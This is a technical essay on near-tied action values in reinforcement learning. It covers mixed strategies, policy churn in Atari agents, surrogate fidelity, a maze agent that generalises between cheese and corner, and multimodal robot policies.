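Singh and colleagues compare hidden state to a game in which a player doesn't know the opponent's move. Suppose the winner of rock-paper-scissors gains 1, the loser loses 1 and a draw scores 0. Against an opponent who plays each action a third of the time, all three actions have a value of 0.

Game theorists call a probability distribution over actions a mixed strategy. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player could gain by changing only their own. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, prove that in any equilibrium of a finite game, every action that a player uses with positive probability is a best response to the other players' strategies. Otherwise, the player could gain by shifting probability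 from a worse action to a better one. So a player who mixes in equilibrium must value all the actions in the mixture exactly equally.

Equal values do not require equal probabilities. Suppose rock beating scissors now pays 2, and costs the loser 2. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, q and s, the three actions are worth:

- rock: 2s − q
- paper: r − s
- scissors: q − 2r

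The game is zero-sum and symmetric, so each action must be worth 0 at equilibrium. That requires r = s and q = 2r, so the probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Paper is twice as probable as rock or scissors, although all three actions have the same value.

The larger prize for winning with rock also reduces rock's probability from 1/3 to 1/4. The prize makes scissors riskier, so players use scissors less and paper more, and the extra paper cancels rock's advantage. If the prize is x, paper has probability x/(2 + x) and each of the others 1/(2 + x). A prize of 1.04 gives paper 34.2 per cent and the others 32.9 per cent each. Paper's small lead in this near tie comes entirely from the larger prize, but players have no reason to choose paper over rock in any given round.

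A greedy agent would play paper every time instead of using the 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 mixture, and an opponent who noticed could win every round with scissors. Equal thirds are no longer safe either, because an opponent who always plays rock gains an average of 1/3 per round against them. Only the equilibrium mixture guarantees an average of at least 0 against every opponent. At the ladder, however, any division of probability between walking and jumping right would do equally well.

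Osborne and Rubinstein give another game in which a player's probabilities depend on the other player's payoffs. A soldier on night guard can sleep or stay awake, and an officer can inspect or not. The soldier gets 2 for staying awake, 3 for sleeping undetected and 1 for being caught. With the officer's payoffs in their example, the soldier sleeps half the time and the officer inspects half the time. If the soldier's payoff for being caught drops from 1 to −10, the soldier still sleeps half the time, but the officer inspects only one night in 13. If instead the officer's payoff for catching a sleeping soldier rises from 1 to 9, the soldier sleeps only 10 per cent of the time. The soldier's own rewards and punishments therefore don't explain the soldier's 50/50 split.

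### What a mixed strategy describes

Game theorists disagree about what the probabilities in a mixed strategy refer to. In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) uses mixed strategies as one of three test cases for the word "strategy", and argues that its conventional meaning does not match how theorists use it. He argues that a strategy includes both a player's plan and the considerations that make it optimal. On this view, an explanation of the soldier's strategy must cover the officer as well as the soldier's plan.

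The most literal reading is that the player deliberately uses a random device. Osborne and Rubinstein accept that people sometimes do this, as when poker players randomly bluff and governments randomly audit taxpayers. But they object that equilibrium doesn't capture why they do it. A tax authority cares how often it audits and wants taxpayers to know the rate, whereas a player in equilibrium is indifferent among all mixtures of its best responses. Against an opponent who plays 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, always playing paper earns the same 0 as the equilibrium mixture. So even a player that literally randomises need not prefer paper, or even the mixture.

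*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* gives each player a reason to care about its mixture by assuming it thinks the opponent might find out what that mixture is. Suppose the chance of this is t, and that an opponent who finds out plays the best reply, while one who doesn't plays the equilibrium mixture. Always playing paper then earns −t on average, while the equilibrium mixture earns 0 and every other mixture earns less than 0. For any t above 0, the player strictly prefers the equilibrium mixture to any other, although it still has no favourite among the three actions. A game-playing program is in a similar position when its opponents can study thousands of its past games.

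In a second reading, each player picks a definite action, and a player's mixed strategy describes the other players' beliefs about what that player will do. "Paper with probability 1/2" then measures the opponent's uncertainty. Brandenburger and Aumann (1995) use this reading in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* and prove that two players' beliefs form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows what the other believes. A player who plays paper has chosen it but does not prefer it, because all three actions have the same expected payoff given that player's beliefs. Osborne and Rubinstein object that this reading predicts only that each player will use one of its best responses.

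The probabilities can also describe a population in which, for example, a quarter of the players always play rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. Osborne (2004), in *An introduction to game theory*, treats this as equivalent to a population in which every player randomises with those probabilities. You therefore can't tell from a record that pools many players' moves whether any of them mixes. Under the population reading, we also need to explain why the proportions persist. Osborne and Rubinstein analyse a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players earn a little for a draw. If everyone plays equal thirds, a few newcomers who always play rock do as well as everyone else against the majority and better against each other, so the original population is not stable.

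Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, offers the reading most favourable to the word "prefers". In his model, each player's payoffs include small private differences that the others can't see. In the original guard game, suppose the soldier has a slight taste for sleeping or for staying awake, which varies from night to night and is equally likely to lie anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01, and the officer has a similar taste about inspecting. In one equilibrium, the soldier sleeps whenever the taste for sleeping is positive. That happens on half of all nights, so the officer still faces a 50/50 chance, but the soldier has a strict preference almost every night. More generally, as the private differences shrink, the frequencies approach those of the mixed equilibrium. Theorists call this purification, because it replaces a mixed strategy with definite choices. Bhaskar and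 Stinchcombe (2024), in *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, extend the approach to games in which players move in turn.

Under purification, "the soldier preferred to sleep" is true on a given night, but it depends on a difference of at most 0.01 that the description of the game leaves out. Osborne and Rubinstein find it hard to accept that deliberate choices depend on factors the player considers irrelevant. In their example, a manager's decisions depend on breakfast, so a change in the price of eggs could upset the equilibrium. They say that anyone who applies this reading to a real situation should identify the hidden factors, and that people rarely do.

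We can test which reading fits a trained agent by giving it exactly the same observation many times and changing only the seed of its random number generator. If its actions vary, it is randomising. The random number is not a private payoff, so purification does not justify saying that the agent preferred the action it drew. If the action never varies for a given observation but changes with details that should not matter, such as the colour of the background, the agent resembles Harsanyi's players. An explanation can then describe a definite choice, provided it names the detail responsible, but the agent's sensitivity to that detail does not show that it values the two actions differently.

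### Why this action, and why this mixture

Suppose an agent with the 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 policy plays paper. Its program drew a random number between 0 and 1, and the number fell in the half of the range assigned to paper. Only that draw distinguishes this round from one in which the agent plays rock, since the rules, the opponent and the action values are the same. The agent therefore had no reason to choose paper in this round. The same is true of a single step in the corridor, where both actions have an average value of −10.10 given what the agent can see.

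An explanation can give reasons for avoiding the actions outside the mixture, but not for choosing one action inside it over another. If the game had a fourth action, "resign", that always gave a payoff of -3, it would be correct to say that the agent played paper instead of resigning because resigning is worse.

Both problems have a reason for the particular mixture. In the game, an opponent can exploit any other mixture, and the prize for rock determines the probability of paper. If the prize rises to 3, the equilibrium probability of paper rises to 3/5. In the corridor, the mixture gives the shortest expected journey for an agent that starts on the left and cannot tell where it is. If the second square worked like the others, the best policy would be to always choose "right".

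These answers explain what the best policy is. They also explain a particular agent only if its training found that policy for those reasons. An agent that chooses "right" 59 per cent of the time may have stopped learning on the way from 50 to 100 per cent. Retraining it in a changed environment can help to distinguish these cases. A successful learner should settle near 55 per cent if it starts in the second square instead of the first, and near 100 per cent if the second square no longer reverses the agent's moves.

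## Atari agents whose top-ranked action keeps changing during training

An agent that learns action values usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, so at any moment it has one top-ranked action in each state. But training keeps changing the estimates, and the ranking changes with them. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how fast this happens in agents learning to play Atari games. A single training update typically changed the top action in about a tenth of all states, and the changes continued after the agents had stopped improving.

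### How often the top action changes

One of their two agents, DoubleDQN, is a version of the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes in the screen and outputs an estimated value for each action. Each update adjusts the network to fit 32 remembered moves. The agent also keeps an older copy of the network, which it refreshes at intervals. At certain points in training the copy is exactly one update behind. Schaul and colleagues ran both networks on the same remembered screens at those points and compared their argmax actions. Their measure of change in a state is

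W(π, π′|s) = ½ Σ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|

The total variation distance between two policies in a given state is the amount of probability that moves from one action to another. For greedy policies, it is 1 if the top-ranked action changes and 0 if it doesn't, so its average over states is the fraction of states where the top-ranked action changed.

Averaged over 15 games, each DoubleDQN update changed the top action in about 9 per cent of states. The figure was about 6 per cent for R2D2, which has a memory, a larger network and much larger batches. DQN makes about 10 million updates in a full training run, so at the 9 per cent rate the top action in the average state would change about a million times. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes to change the top action in 10 per cent of states. The median guess was 1,000,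 and the guesses ranged from 1 to 1,000,000.

Late in training on Pong, when the score had levelled off, each update still changed the top action in about 5 per cent of states. Such changes do not necessarily produce a new way of playing. In R2D2, policies 100 updates apart generally differed in 20 to 60 per cent of states, hardly more than policies 20 updates apart. This is consistent with the top action changing repeatedly in some states and staying the same in the others.

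### Small gaps and small errors

Suppose two actions have true values of 5.01 and 5.00, and the network's estimates are typically off by 0.05. One checkpoint might estimate 5.04 and 4.97, and a later one 4.98 and 5.03. The top-ranked action changes, although each estimate moved by only 0.06.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.071. The true gap of 0.01 is small by comparison, so the network ranks the worse action first 44 per cent of the time. Two checkpoints with independent errors have different top actions 49 per cent of the time, almost as often as two coin tosses differ. With an action gap of 0.20, the network would get the order wrong only about once in 430 cases. Errors before and after a single update are closely related, so one update reverses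 the order less often than these figures suggest. (Rounding errors can flip a language model's most probable next token in much the same way.)

Schaul and colleagues tested whether small action gaps contribute to churn by using advantage learning, a method that widens them. Each update lowers an action's value by a fraction α of its current gap from the best action. If the original gap is g, the new gap g′ settles where g′ = g + αg′, so g′ = g/(1 − α). With α at 0.9, the gap between values of 5.01 and 5.00 grows from 0.01 to 0.10. If the estimation error stayed at 0.05, the network would get the order wrong 8 per cent of the time instead of 44.

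Churn fell substantially under advantage learning as the gaps widened. The wider gaps make the ranking more stable, but they aren't evidence of stronger preferences. In the example, the worse action still earns only 0.01 less reward, and the training method added the other 0.09 of the gap.

### Tests of other causes

Equivalent actions accounted for much of the entropy in Miner, but Schaul and colleagues concluded that most changes in R2D2's top-ranked action are not between equivalent actions. Giving R2D2 the full set of 18 Atari actions in every game, including games that need only a few of them, had little effect on the rate of change. They also recorded which actions replaced which. In Pong, only moving up, moving down and staying still matter, but the changes did not follow those groups. When they gave the agent three copies of every action, the changes were not confined to swaps between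 copies. These comparisons used actions that are equivalent throughout a game, so they are less informative about actions that are equivalent only in certain states.

The researchers then took partly trained DoubleDQN agents and changed one condition at a time. Churn stayed high when they fixed the policy that generated the training data, and when they replaced the agent's moving learning targets with the rewards that a fixed policy earned. It dropped sharply when they froze every layer except the last, which left the agent learning a linear function of fixed features. They argue that churn needs both noisy updates and a nonlinear network in which each update can shift the values of all actions in all states.

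The true action values are available for Catch, a small game in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball, so churn can be compared with them. Late in training, the changes were concentrated in states with an action gap of zero, for example when the ball was still high and the paddle had plenty of time. Changes became rarer in states where the next move decided the outcome. Nobody has the true action values for the Atari games, so the evidence is less direct, but Pong's steady score suggests that many of its late changes were harmless too.

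The top action also keeps changing in agents that learn a stochastic policy directly. In preliminary tests of IMPALA, which learns action probabilities along with state values, it changed about as often as in the value-learning agents. The changes died out only because the training schedule gradually shrank the updates to zero. The final network has a stable top action in every state, but when actions are nearly tied, this may just be the one that was ahead when learning stopped.

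### Making training more consistent

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn*, argue that churn feeds on itself. An update on one batch of states also shifts the network's outputs for other states, and those shifts bias the next update. Their method, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states and adds a penalty to the training loss:

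λ × average of [Q_now(s,a) − Q_previous(s,a)]²

The penalty discourages changes to values that the update was not meant to affect. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, CHAIN made the top action change less often and improved the agents' scores.

This is compatible with Schaul and colleagues' finding that churn helps agents explore, because agents need much less churn than DQN produces. DoubleDQN learned well in many games without any deliberate random moves, but its performance often collapsed when the researchers also removed most of the churn from its behaviour by making it act with the old copy of its network. Acting with a copy refreshed about once every 1,000 updates still kept most of the benefit.

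Tang and Berseth also found churn in PPO. PPO's clipping acts only on states in the current batch, so the action probabilities in other states can drift past the clipping limit. CHAIN reduced this drift too. It raised PPO's average score from 3,014 to 4,917 on a simulated four-legged robot, using a network four times the usual width.

CHAIN slows changes within one training run, but it doesn't determine which of two tied actions should rank first, so two runs can still settle on different ones. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) address differences between runs. They consider two softmax policies with the same temperature, whose value estimates for any action in a given state differ by at most Δ. If the temperature is at least Δ/κ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies is at most 2κ.

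In the earlier example, one network estimated 5.04 and 4.97 and the other 4.98 and 5.03, so Δ is 0.06. At a temperature of 0.6, κ is 0.1 and the theorem limits the divergence to at most 0.2 nats. The actual policies, 53/47 and 48/52, have different argmax actions but are almost the same as distributions, with a divergence of only 0.005 nats.

Hussing and colleagues train two value networks within each run and raise the temperature where the networks disagree, because a run can't compare its values with those of future runs. Over 18 simulated control tasks, this reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude without lowering performance, although the agents needed somewhat more experience to learn. The runs agree more because each agent acts more randomly where its values are uncertain, so their agreement doesn't show that the agents have clearer preferences.

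### Two checkpoints, two explanations

Suppose the two highest action values are 5.01 and 5.00 in 40 per cent of a game's states and differ by 0.20 in the rest. With independent errors of 0.05, two checkpoints have different top actions in about 20 per cent of all states. Almost all of these differences occur in the nearly tied states, where choosing the worse action lowers the value by 0.01, so the two checkpoints play about equally well.

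In one of the near-tied states, explanations of the argmax action would still differ between the two checkpoints. One might give reasons for going left and the other for going right. Both could describe their own network accurately, but neither would reveal a lasting preference of the trained agent. An explainer can test for this by saving several checkpoints after the score levels off and comparing their top actions. If the top action varies, "the agent prefers left" is true only of a particular checkpoint.

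Even if policies chose the same actions, their reasons could differ. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) trained several policies on the same expert data, verified that they behaved identically, and found that they still differed internally.

### Copying the top action or the whole distribution

Near ties also cause problems for surrogates, which are simpler models trained to imitate an agent so that people can read them instead. Training one policy to imitate another is called policy distillation. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) used it mainly to make agents smaller, but their comparison of what to copy also applies to surrogates.

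The researchers trained student networks on the outputs of DQN teachers in three ways. The first trained the student to match the teacher's action values by minimizing squared error. The second trained it to predict only the teacher's top action. The third turned the teacher's values into probabilities with a softmax at temperature 0.01 and trained the student to match the whole distribution. The table gives the scores of students with the same network design as their teachers.

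| Game | Teacher | Copying values | Copying the top action | Copying the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 303.9 | 102.9 | 235.9 | 287.8 |
| Freeway | 25.8 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 26.7 |
| Pong | 16.2 | 15.3 | 15.4 | 16.3 |
| Q*bert | 4,589.8 | 5,607.3 | 6,773.5 | 7,112.8 |

Copying the distribution gave the best student in all four games. When the values are 5.01 and 5.00, a student that copies only the top action has to learn 100/0, or 0/100 if estimation error reverses the order. Rusu and colleagues warn that this can amplify noise from the teacher's training. With softmax targets, the same reversal only changes 73/27 to 27/73. When the gap between the values is 0.20, the softmax gives the better action nearly all the probability, so the student still gets a clear signal where the choice matters. Copying the values has the opposite weakness, because an error of 0.01 adds only 0.0001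 to the squared error but can change which action ranks first.

The 73/27 split expresses the teacher's action gap on a scale set by the temperature the researchers chose. It does not describe how often the teacher takes each action, since a DQN agent nearly always takes its top one. A surrogate trained this way can show that a choice was close, provided readers know the temperature and do not mistake the probabilities for action frequencies.

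### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

A decision tree that returns one action per state can't express a close choice, but its training can still take into account how much each choice matters. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, measure the cost of a surrogate's choice in state s as

V(s) − Q(s, surrogate's action)

where V(s) is the value of the agent's own choice. They prove that adding up these costs over the states the surrogate visits gives exactly the total reward it loses compared with the agent.

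They also construct a problem in which ranking two surrogates by simple agreement puts them in the wrong order. In a version with ten moves, the agent walks left along a corridor and turns down at the right moment to collect a reward of 30. A surrogate that always goes left matches the agent's choice in nine of the ten states it visits, but misses the turn and earns nothing. One that always goes right matches the agent's choice in only one state, but reaches a different reward of 29.5.

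Their algorithm, VIPER, builds a tree in rounds. The current tree plays the game, the agent labels each state the tree reaches with the action it would have taken, and VIPER adds these examples to its data. It then draws a training sample in which each state's chance of inclusion is proportional to

V(s) − min Q(s,a)

which is the cost of the worst possible mistake there, and fits a new tree to the sample. In Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that achieved the perfect score of 21. The same procedure without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to do as well.

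VIPER weights each state by the gap between its best and worst action values, however close the top two are. A state with action values of 5.01, 5.00 and 4.99 has a weight of only 0.02, so it has little effect on the tree. If the third action is worth 0 instead, the weight is 5.01, about 250 times as much. The tree should avoid that third action, but the tree-fitting step penalizes every mismatch in a state equally, so VIPER may also add nodes just to separate the actions worth 5.01 and 5.00.

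For agents without action values, VIPER uses the logarithms of the action probabilities. The ladder state then has a weight of ln(0.27/0.23), or 0.16, while a state with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has a weight of 4.57. This substitution is sound for an agent that satisfies the softmax identity. For a PPO agent, the weight measures how concentrated the probabilities are, which may be only weakly related to how much reward a mistake would lose.

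More recent work deals with ties more directly. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) fits trees to a policy for managing an overloaded language-model service. Its stated fitting objective is the loss from the action the tree chooses, weighted by how often each state occurs, so choosing either of two exactly tied actions adds no loss. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) gives the tree learner a set of acceptable actions for each state and counts any of them as correct.

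Even exact ties can cause problems. If an agent has unlimited time to reach a goal, waiting one step may be as good as moving, but an agent that always waits never arrives. In goal-reaching tasks, *dtControl2+ε* therefore accepts only optimal actions that also make progress towards the goal.

### What agreement scores count

Researchers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the percentage of states in which it chooses the same action as the agent. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), for example, trains its trees to minimise mismatches and reports the share of matches on 20,000 new examples. This score counts a swap between tied actions as a full error.

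In the game described above, where 40 per cent of states are nearly tied, using one checkpoint as a surrogate for the other would give a fidelity of about 80 per cent. A tree that matched the agent in every near tie but chose wrongly in a tenth of all states, each with a gap of 0.20, would have a higher fidelity of 90 per cent, even though its mismatches involve about eight times as much value when averaged over all states (0.02 against 0.0025).

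A surrogate's fidelity to its agent can differ widely from its performance. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained surrogates for agents in two Atari games and LunarLander, a simulated landing task. For a DQN agent in LunarLander, a decision tree matched the agent in 78.0 per cent of states but earned only 45.6 per cent of its reward. A logistic regression matched the agent in 73.0 per cent of states and earned 198.4 per cent of its reward. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2025) found that a surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man played badly despite a fidelity of 82.9 per cent, while one for Road Runner outscored its agent with a fidelity of 54.7 per cent.

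Neither study checked whether the mismatches were near ties. Some could have been harmless. Others could have come at critical moments or led the surrogate into states that its training data did not cover. Qian and colleagues respond by treating reward as the main measure and fidelity as secondary. That makes sense for choosing a controller but less for choosing an explanation, because a surrogate that earns almost twice the agent's reward behaves differently from the agent.

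A more informative report would give both the mismatches and the value lost because of them. *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) similarly reports the share of states where two policies differ and a bound on the value lost. Researchers could also report fidelity separately for states with small and large action gaps. Someone who wants to predict the agent's next move needs to know about mismatches in near ties, even if they don't reduce value.

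When the agent samples its actions, fidelity can also score a poor surrogate above a perfect copy of the policy. At the ladder, a surrogate that always climbs matches the agent's action 27 per cent of the time, while a perfect copy that samples independently matches it only 25 per cent of the time (0.27² + 0.26² + 0.24² + 0.23²). Schaul and colleagues' measure W avoids this problem by comparing the action probabilities directly. It is 0 for the perfect copy and 0.73 for the surrogate that always climbs.

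## A maze agent divided between two destinations

Most changes of top action in the Atari agents seemed to matter little, because the tied actions led to similar scores. A near tie matters more when the two leading actions take the agent to different places. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze, sometimes to a piece of cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

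### Where the two routes part

Other researchers had trained the network with PPO on 100,000 randomly generated ProcGen mazes. The mouse earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which during training always lay within the top-right five-by-five squares. When the cheese was placed anywhere in the maze, the mouse went to it in some mazes, ignored it and headed for the top right in others, and occasionally reached neither. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent still navigates competently but towards something its developers did not intend.

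The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares. Unless the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the routes to the cheese and the corner start out the same and split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent once in each of 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was 71.4 per cent accurate. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, was 82.4 per cent accurate on mazes not used to fit it.

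The regression used three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The larger each distance, the less likely the mouse was to reach the cheese. It is surprising that the straight-line distance from the decision square helps predict this, since only the number of steps should matter to an agent that just wanted its reward soon. But the two distances from the decision square are closely correlated, and leaving out either one lowers the accuracy by less than a percentage point, so there is only modest evidence that each has a separate effect.

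### Drawing a policy as arrows

A single run shows only the squares the mouse happened to visit. To see the whole policy, Mini and colleagues placed the mouse on every free square in turn, read off the action probabilities and drew an arrow with the components

x = π(right|s) − π(left|s)

y = π(up|s) − π(down|s)

The network has the same 15 outputs as the Miner agents, so the researchers first added up the probabilities of outputs with the same effect, leaving four moves and doing nothing. The table gives the net arrow for five invented states.

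| Up | Down | Left | Right | Nothing | Net arrow (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | (0, 0) |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | (0.45, 0.45) |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | (0, 0.90) |

In the first state, the agent is split between two opposite corridors. In the second it moves at random, and in the third it is certain to stay where it is. The arrow has length zero in all three. The fourth state has a diagonal arrow of length 0.64, although the agent can't move diagonally and the square in that direction may be a wall.

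The first and fourth states have the same 45/45 split, but how a near tie looks in the picture depends on the angle between the routes. The split disappears when the routes leave in opposite directions and looks like a fairly firm decision when they leave at right angles.

The researchers acknowledge that the net arrow leaves two degrees of freedom open. Five probabilities that add up to one contain four free numbers, and an arrow has only two. The missing two are the total probability of moving horizontally and the total probability of moving vertically. The researchers say the net arrows seem fine in practice for judging the mouse's behaviour by eye. That is reasonable in a corridor, where one direction usually has most of the probability, but less so at the decision squares. The researchers also drew a fuller version with a separate arrow for each direction, which loses no information.

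Net arrows have one advantage over a label for the most likely action. If the probabilities of up and right change from 0.46 and 0.44 to 0.44 and 0.46, the label changes from up to right, but the arrow turns by only about 2.5 degrees.

### Swapping activations at the decision square

Mini and colleagues also examined a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, called activations, laid out like the maze. The researchers picked out by eye 11 channels whose activations seemed to mark the location of the cheese. They then ran the network on one maze while replacing those channels' activations with the ones from another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should redirect the mouse when it isn't.

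The score was how often the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed that action in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11 per cent when they matched.

This score counts very small effects when two routes are nearly tied. If the route to the cheese has a probability of 0.46 and the route to the corner 0.44, a swap that moves 0.02 from the cheese to the corner counts as a full change. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.05, a swap that moves 0.30 counts as no change. The 40 per cent therefore depends on both the strength of the swap and how many decision squares were nearly tied before it. Some of the 11 per cent could also come from slight disturbances at near ties, although Mini and colleagues suggest that the channels carry a little information besides the cheese's location. Near ties affect both conditions,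 so the difference between them is still good evidence that the location matters, but it doesn't measure how much probability moved.

A second measure averages the change in action probabilities over all free squares in 30 mazes. The average change was 0.88 per cent when the cheese locations matched and 1.26 per cent when the second maze was chosen at random, a much smaller difference than the one between 11 and 40. The average includes many squares where the cheese may hardly affect the next move. Mini and colleagues warn that many tiny changes could produce the same average as a few large ones at pivotal squares.

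The change in the probability of taking the cheese route at the decision square is more informative, and the researchers measured it for a different intervention. They recorded the layer's activations with and without cheese while the mouse stood at the start, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector on every later step lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes, a fall too large to result from flipped near ties.

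### Two goals or one undecided preference

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues "multiple, context-dependent goals", meaning that features of the maze determine where the mouse goes. A rival reading is that the agent has one undecided preference. It leans about equally towards both destinations, and the random draw determines which one it goes to.

The regression rules out the simplest version of the rival reading, in which the mouse has a 71.4 per cent chance of reaching the cheese in every maze. If that were true, no feature of the maze could raise the accuracy of predictions above 71.4 per cent. But the agent could still be undecided in some mazes. Suppose its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.95 in 60 per cent of mazes and 0.36 in the rest. It then reaches the cheese in 71.4 per cent of runs, and a forecaster who knew those chances exactly would be right 82.6 per cent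 of the time, almost the accuracy of the regression. An agent that always went to the same place in a given maze would also fit the data, if the three distances captured only part of what decided its destination.

Playing each maze twice would help separate these possibilities. The agent in the example would either get the cheese both times or miss it both times in 76 per cent of mazes. An agent with the same 71.4 per cent chance in every maze would repeat its outcome in 59 per cent of them, and an agent that never varied within a maze would always repeat it. The regression data contain only one run per maze, so they can't provide this figure. The median probability of 0.81 suggests a clear leaning at many decision squares, but it describes a single step, and a mouse without memory may turn back on the next.

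Changing the activations also provides evidence about whether the two destinations depend on separate influences inside the network. The mouse still tends to head for the top right in mazes without cheese, so this tendency does not require cheese to be present. Mini and colleagues also constructed a "top-right vector", and adding it made the mouse more likely to head for the corner. Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the corner less attractive, and adding the cheese vector did not make the cheese more attractive, although both should have happened if a single variable controlled the balance between cheese and corner. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both of their usual effects, which also fits separate influences better than a single variable.

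This evidence has limits. Subtracting the cheese vector often made the mouse behave as if the cheese were invisible, so the subtraction may remove information about the cheese's location without changing any goal. Two destinations may also be too few to explain the mouse's behavior, since in some mazes it settles well short of the corner.

Later researchers studied how an agent chooses among four targets in Heist, where it has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach the gem. They removed the locks and put each object in its own arm of a cross-shaped maze. The agent went to the blue key first in 93 per cent of trials, consistent with the order it had learned. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went to the green key in 94 per cent of trials. When they subtracted 5.8, it went to the red key in 52 per cent of trials.

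In this agent, the same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths. Their activations were strongly negative over the regions the agent still had to visit and rose towards zero as it collected the objects, so adding a constant to them may work by imitating a later stage of the game. When the researchers set the activations over three of the arms to zero, the agent went to the fourth every time. An agent can therefore have several distinct targets without a separate component for each.

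Some constant between 0 and 4.8 must also make the agent choose the blue and green keys equally often. At that constant, an observer would see a near tie even though the maze and the rewards had not changed. The agent may not normally select its targets this way, because the network was smaller than the one that ran the mouse, most results came from one checkpoint, and large constants push the activations outside their normal range.

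### When the average hits the obstacle

A net arrow averages the agent's moves, but the mouse never carries out that average. A robot with continuous actions, such as steering angles, might do so. For example, a robot might learn to drive past a post by imitating human demonstrators, half of whom steered 30 degrees left and half 30 degrees right. Ordinary regression minimises the average squared error of its predictions. Steering 30 degrees right matches half the demonstrations and misses the others by 60 degrees, for an average squared error of 1,800. Driving straight ahead misses all of them by 30 degrees, for an error of 900. Training therefore favours driving straight into the post, which nobody demonstrated. If 60 per cent of the demonstrators had steered right, the best prediction would be 6 degrees to the right, which might still hit the post.

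The simulated robots that did well by always taking their mean action had policies shaped like a bell curve, with a single peak at the mean. A multimodal policy has a peak on each side of the post, and the mean falls in the gap between them. Reporting the standard deviation as well does not solve the problem, because a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 30 degrees describe both the demonstrators and a driver who steers at random anywhere between 52 degrees left and 52 degrees right. To describe the demonstrators properly, an explanation has to give each route and how often they took it.

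Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, observed this failure in a simulated navigation task with four passages to the target. A deterministic policy frequently got stuck near an obstacle. They also tested flow matching, which turns random noise into a plan of action. Over 100 runs, the flow matching policy used the four passages 20, 24, 29 and 24 times. When they added a training penalty for the distance between the predicted and demonstrated actions, the counts became 10, 36, 40 and 4, as the penalty drew the robot towards the middle.

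### Do robots need several modes?

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) made an influential case that robots need policies with several modes. Its method starts with random noise and removes it step by step, using the robot's current observations, until a short sequence of actions remains. Different starting noise can produce different plans. In a task called Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and can often go round the block on either side. Chi and colleagues report that their policy chose left and right equally often and kept to its choice within each run. Planning a sequence helps the robot keep to one route, because a robot that drew every action separately could alternate between the two.

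Their policy outperformed earlier methods by an average of 46.9 per cent over 15 tasks. In a simulated kitchen, where people had carried out tasks in arbitrary order, one version handled four or more objects in 99 per cent of runs, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier method. But the policy also differed from the earlier methods in other ways, such as network design, so the results don't show that having several modes caused the improvement.

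Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, gave regression policies the same network designs as flow-matching policies and compared the two on 28 benchmarks. Flow matching was more than 5 per cent better on only a handful of tasks, which required high precision and did not include Push-T.

Pan and colleagues also looked for the modes directly. In Push-T, they sampled many plans from a position where left and right were equivalent, and all the plans went to the same side. In another test, the robot carried out the average of 64 sampled plans instead of a single one. If the plans had been split between two sides of an obstacle, the average should have failed badly. The score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 in Push-T, from 0.99 to 0.97 in the kitchen, and from 0.80 to 0.76 in a tool-hanging task.

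Their explanation is that observations have so many dimensions that the demonstrations seldom contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. A network can then learn to go left from one position and right from a slightly different one. In the kitchen, regression policies varied the order of the tasks about as much as flow-matching policies did. These robots resemble Harsanyi's players, who each make a definite choice that depends on a small private detail.

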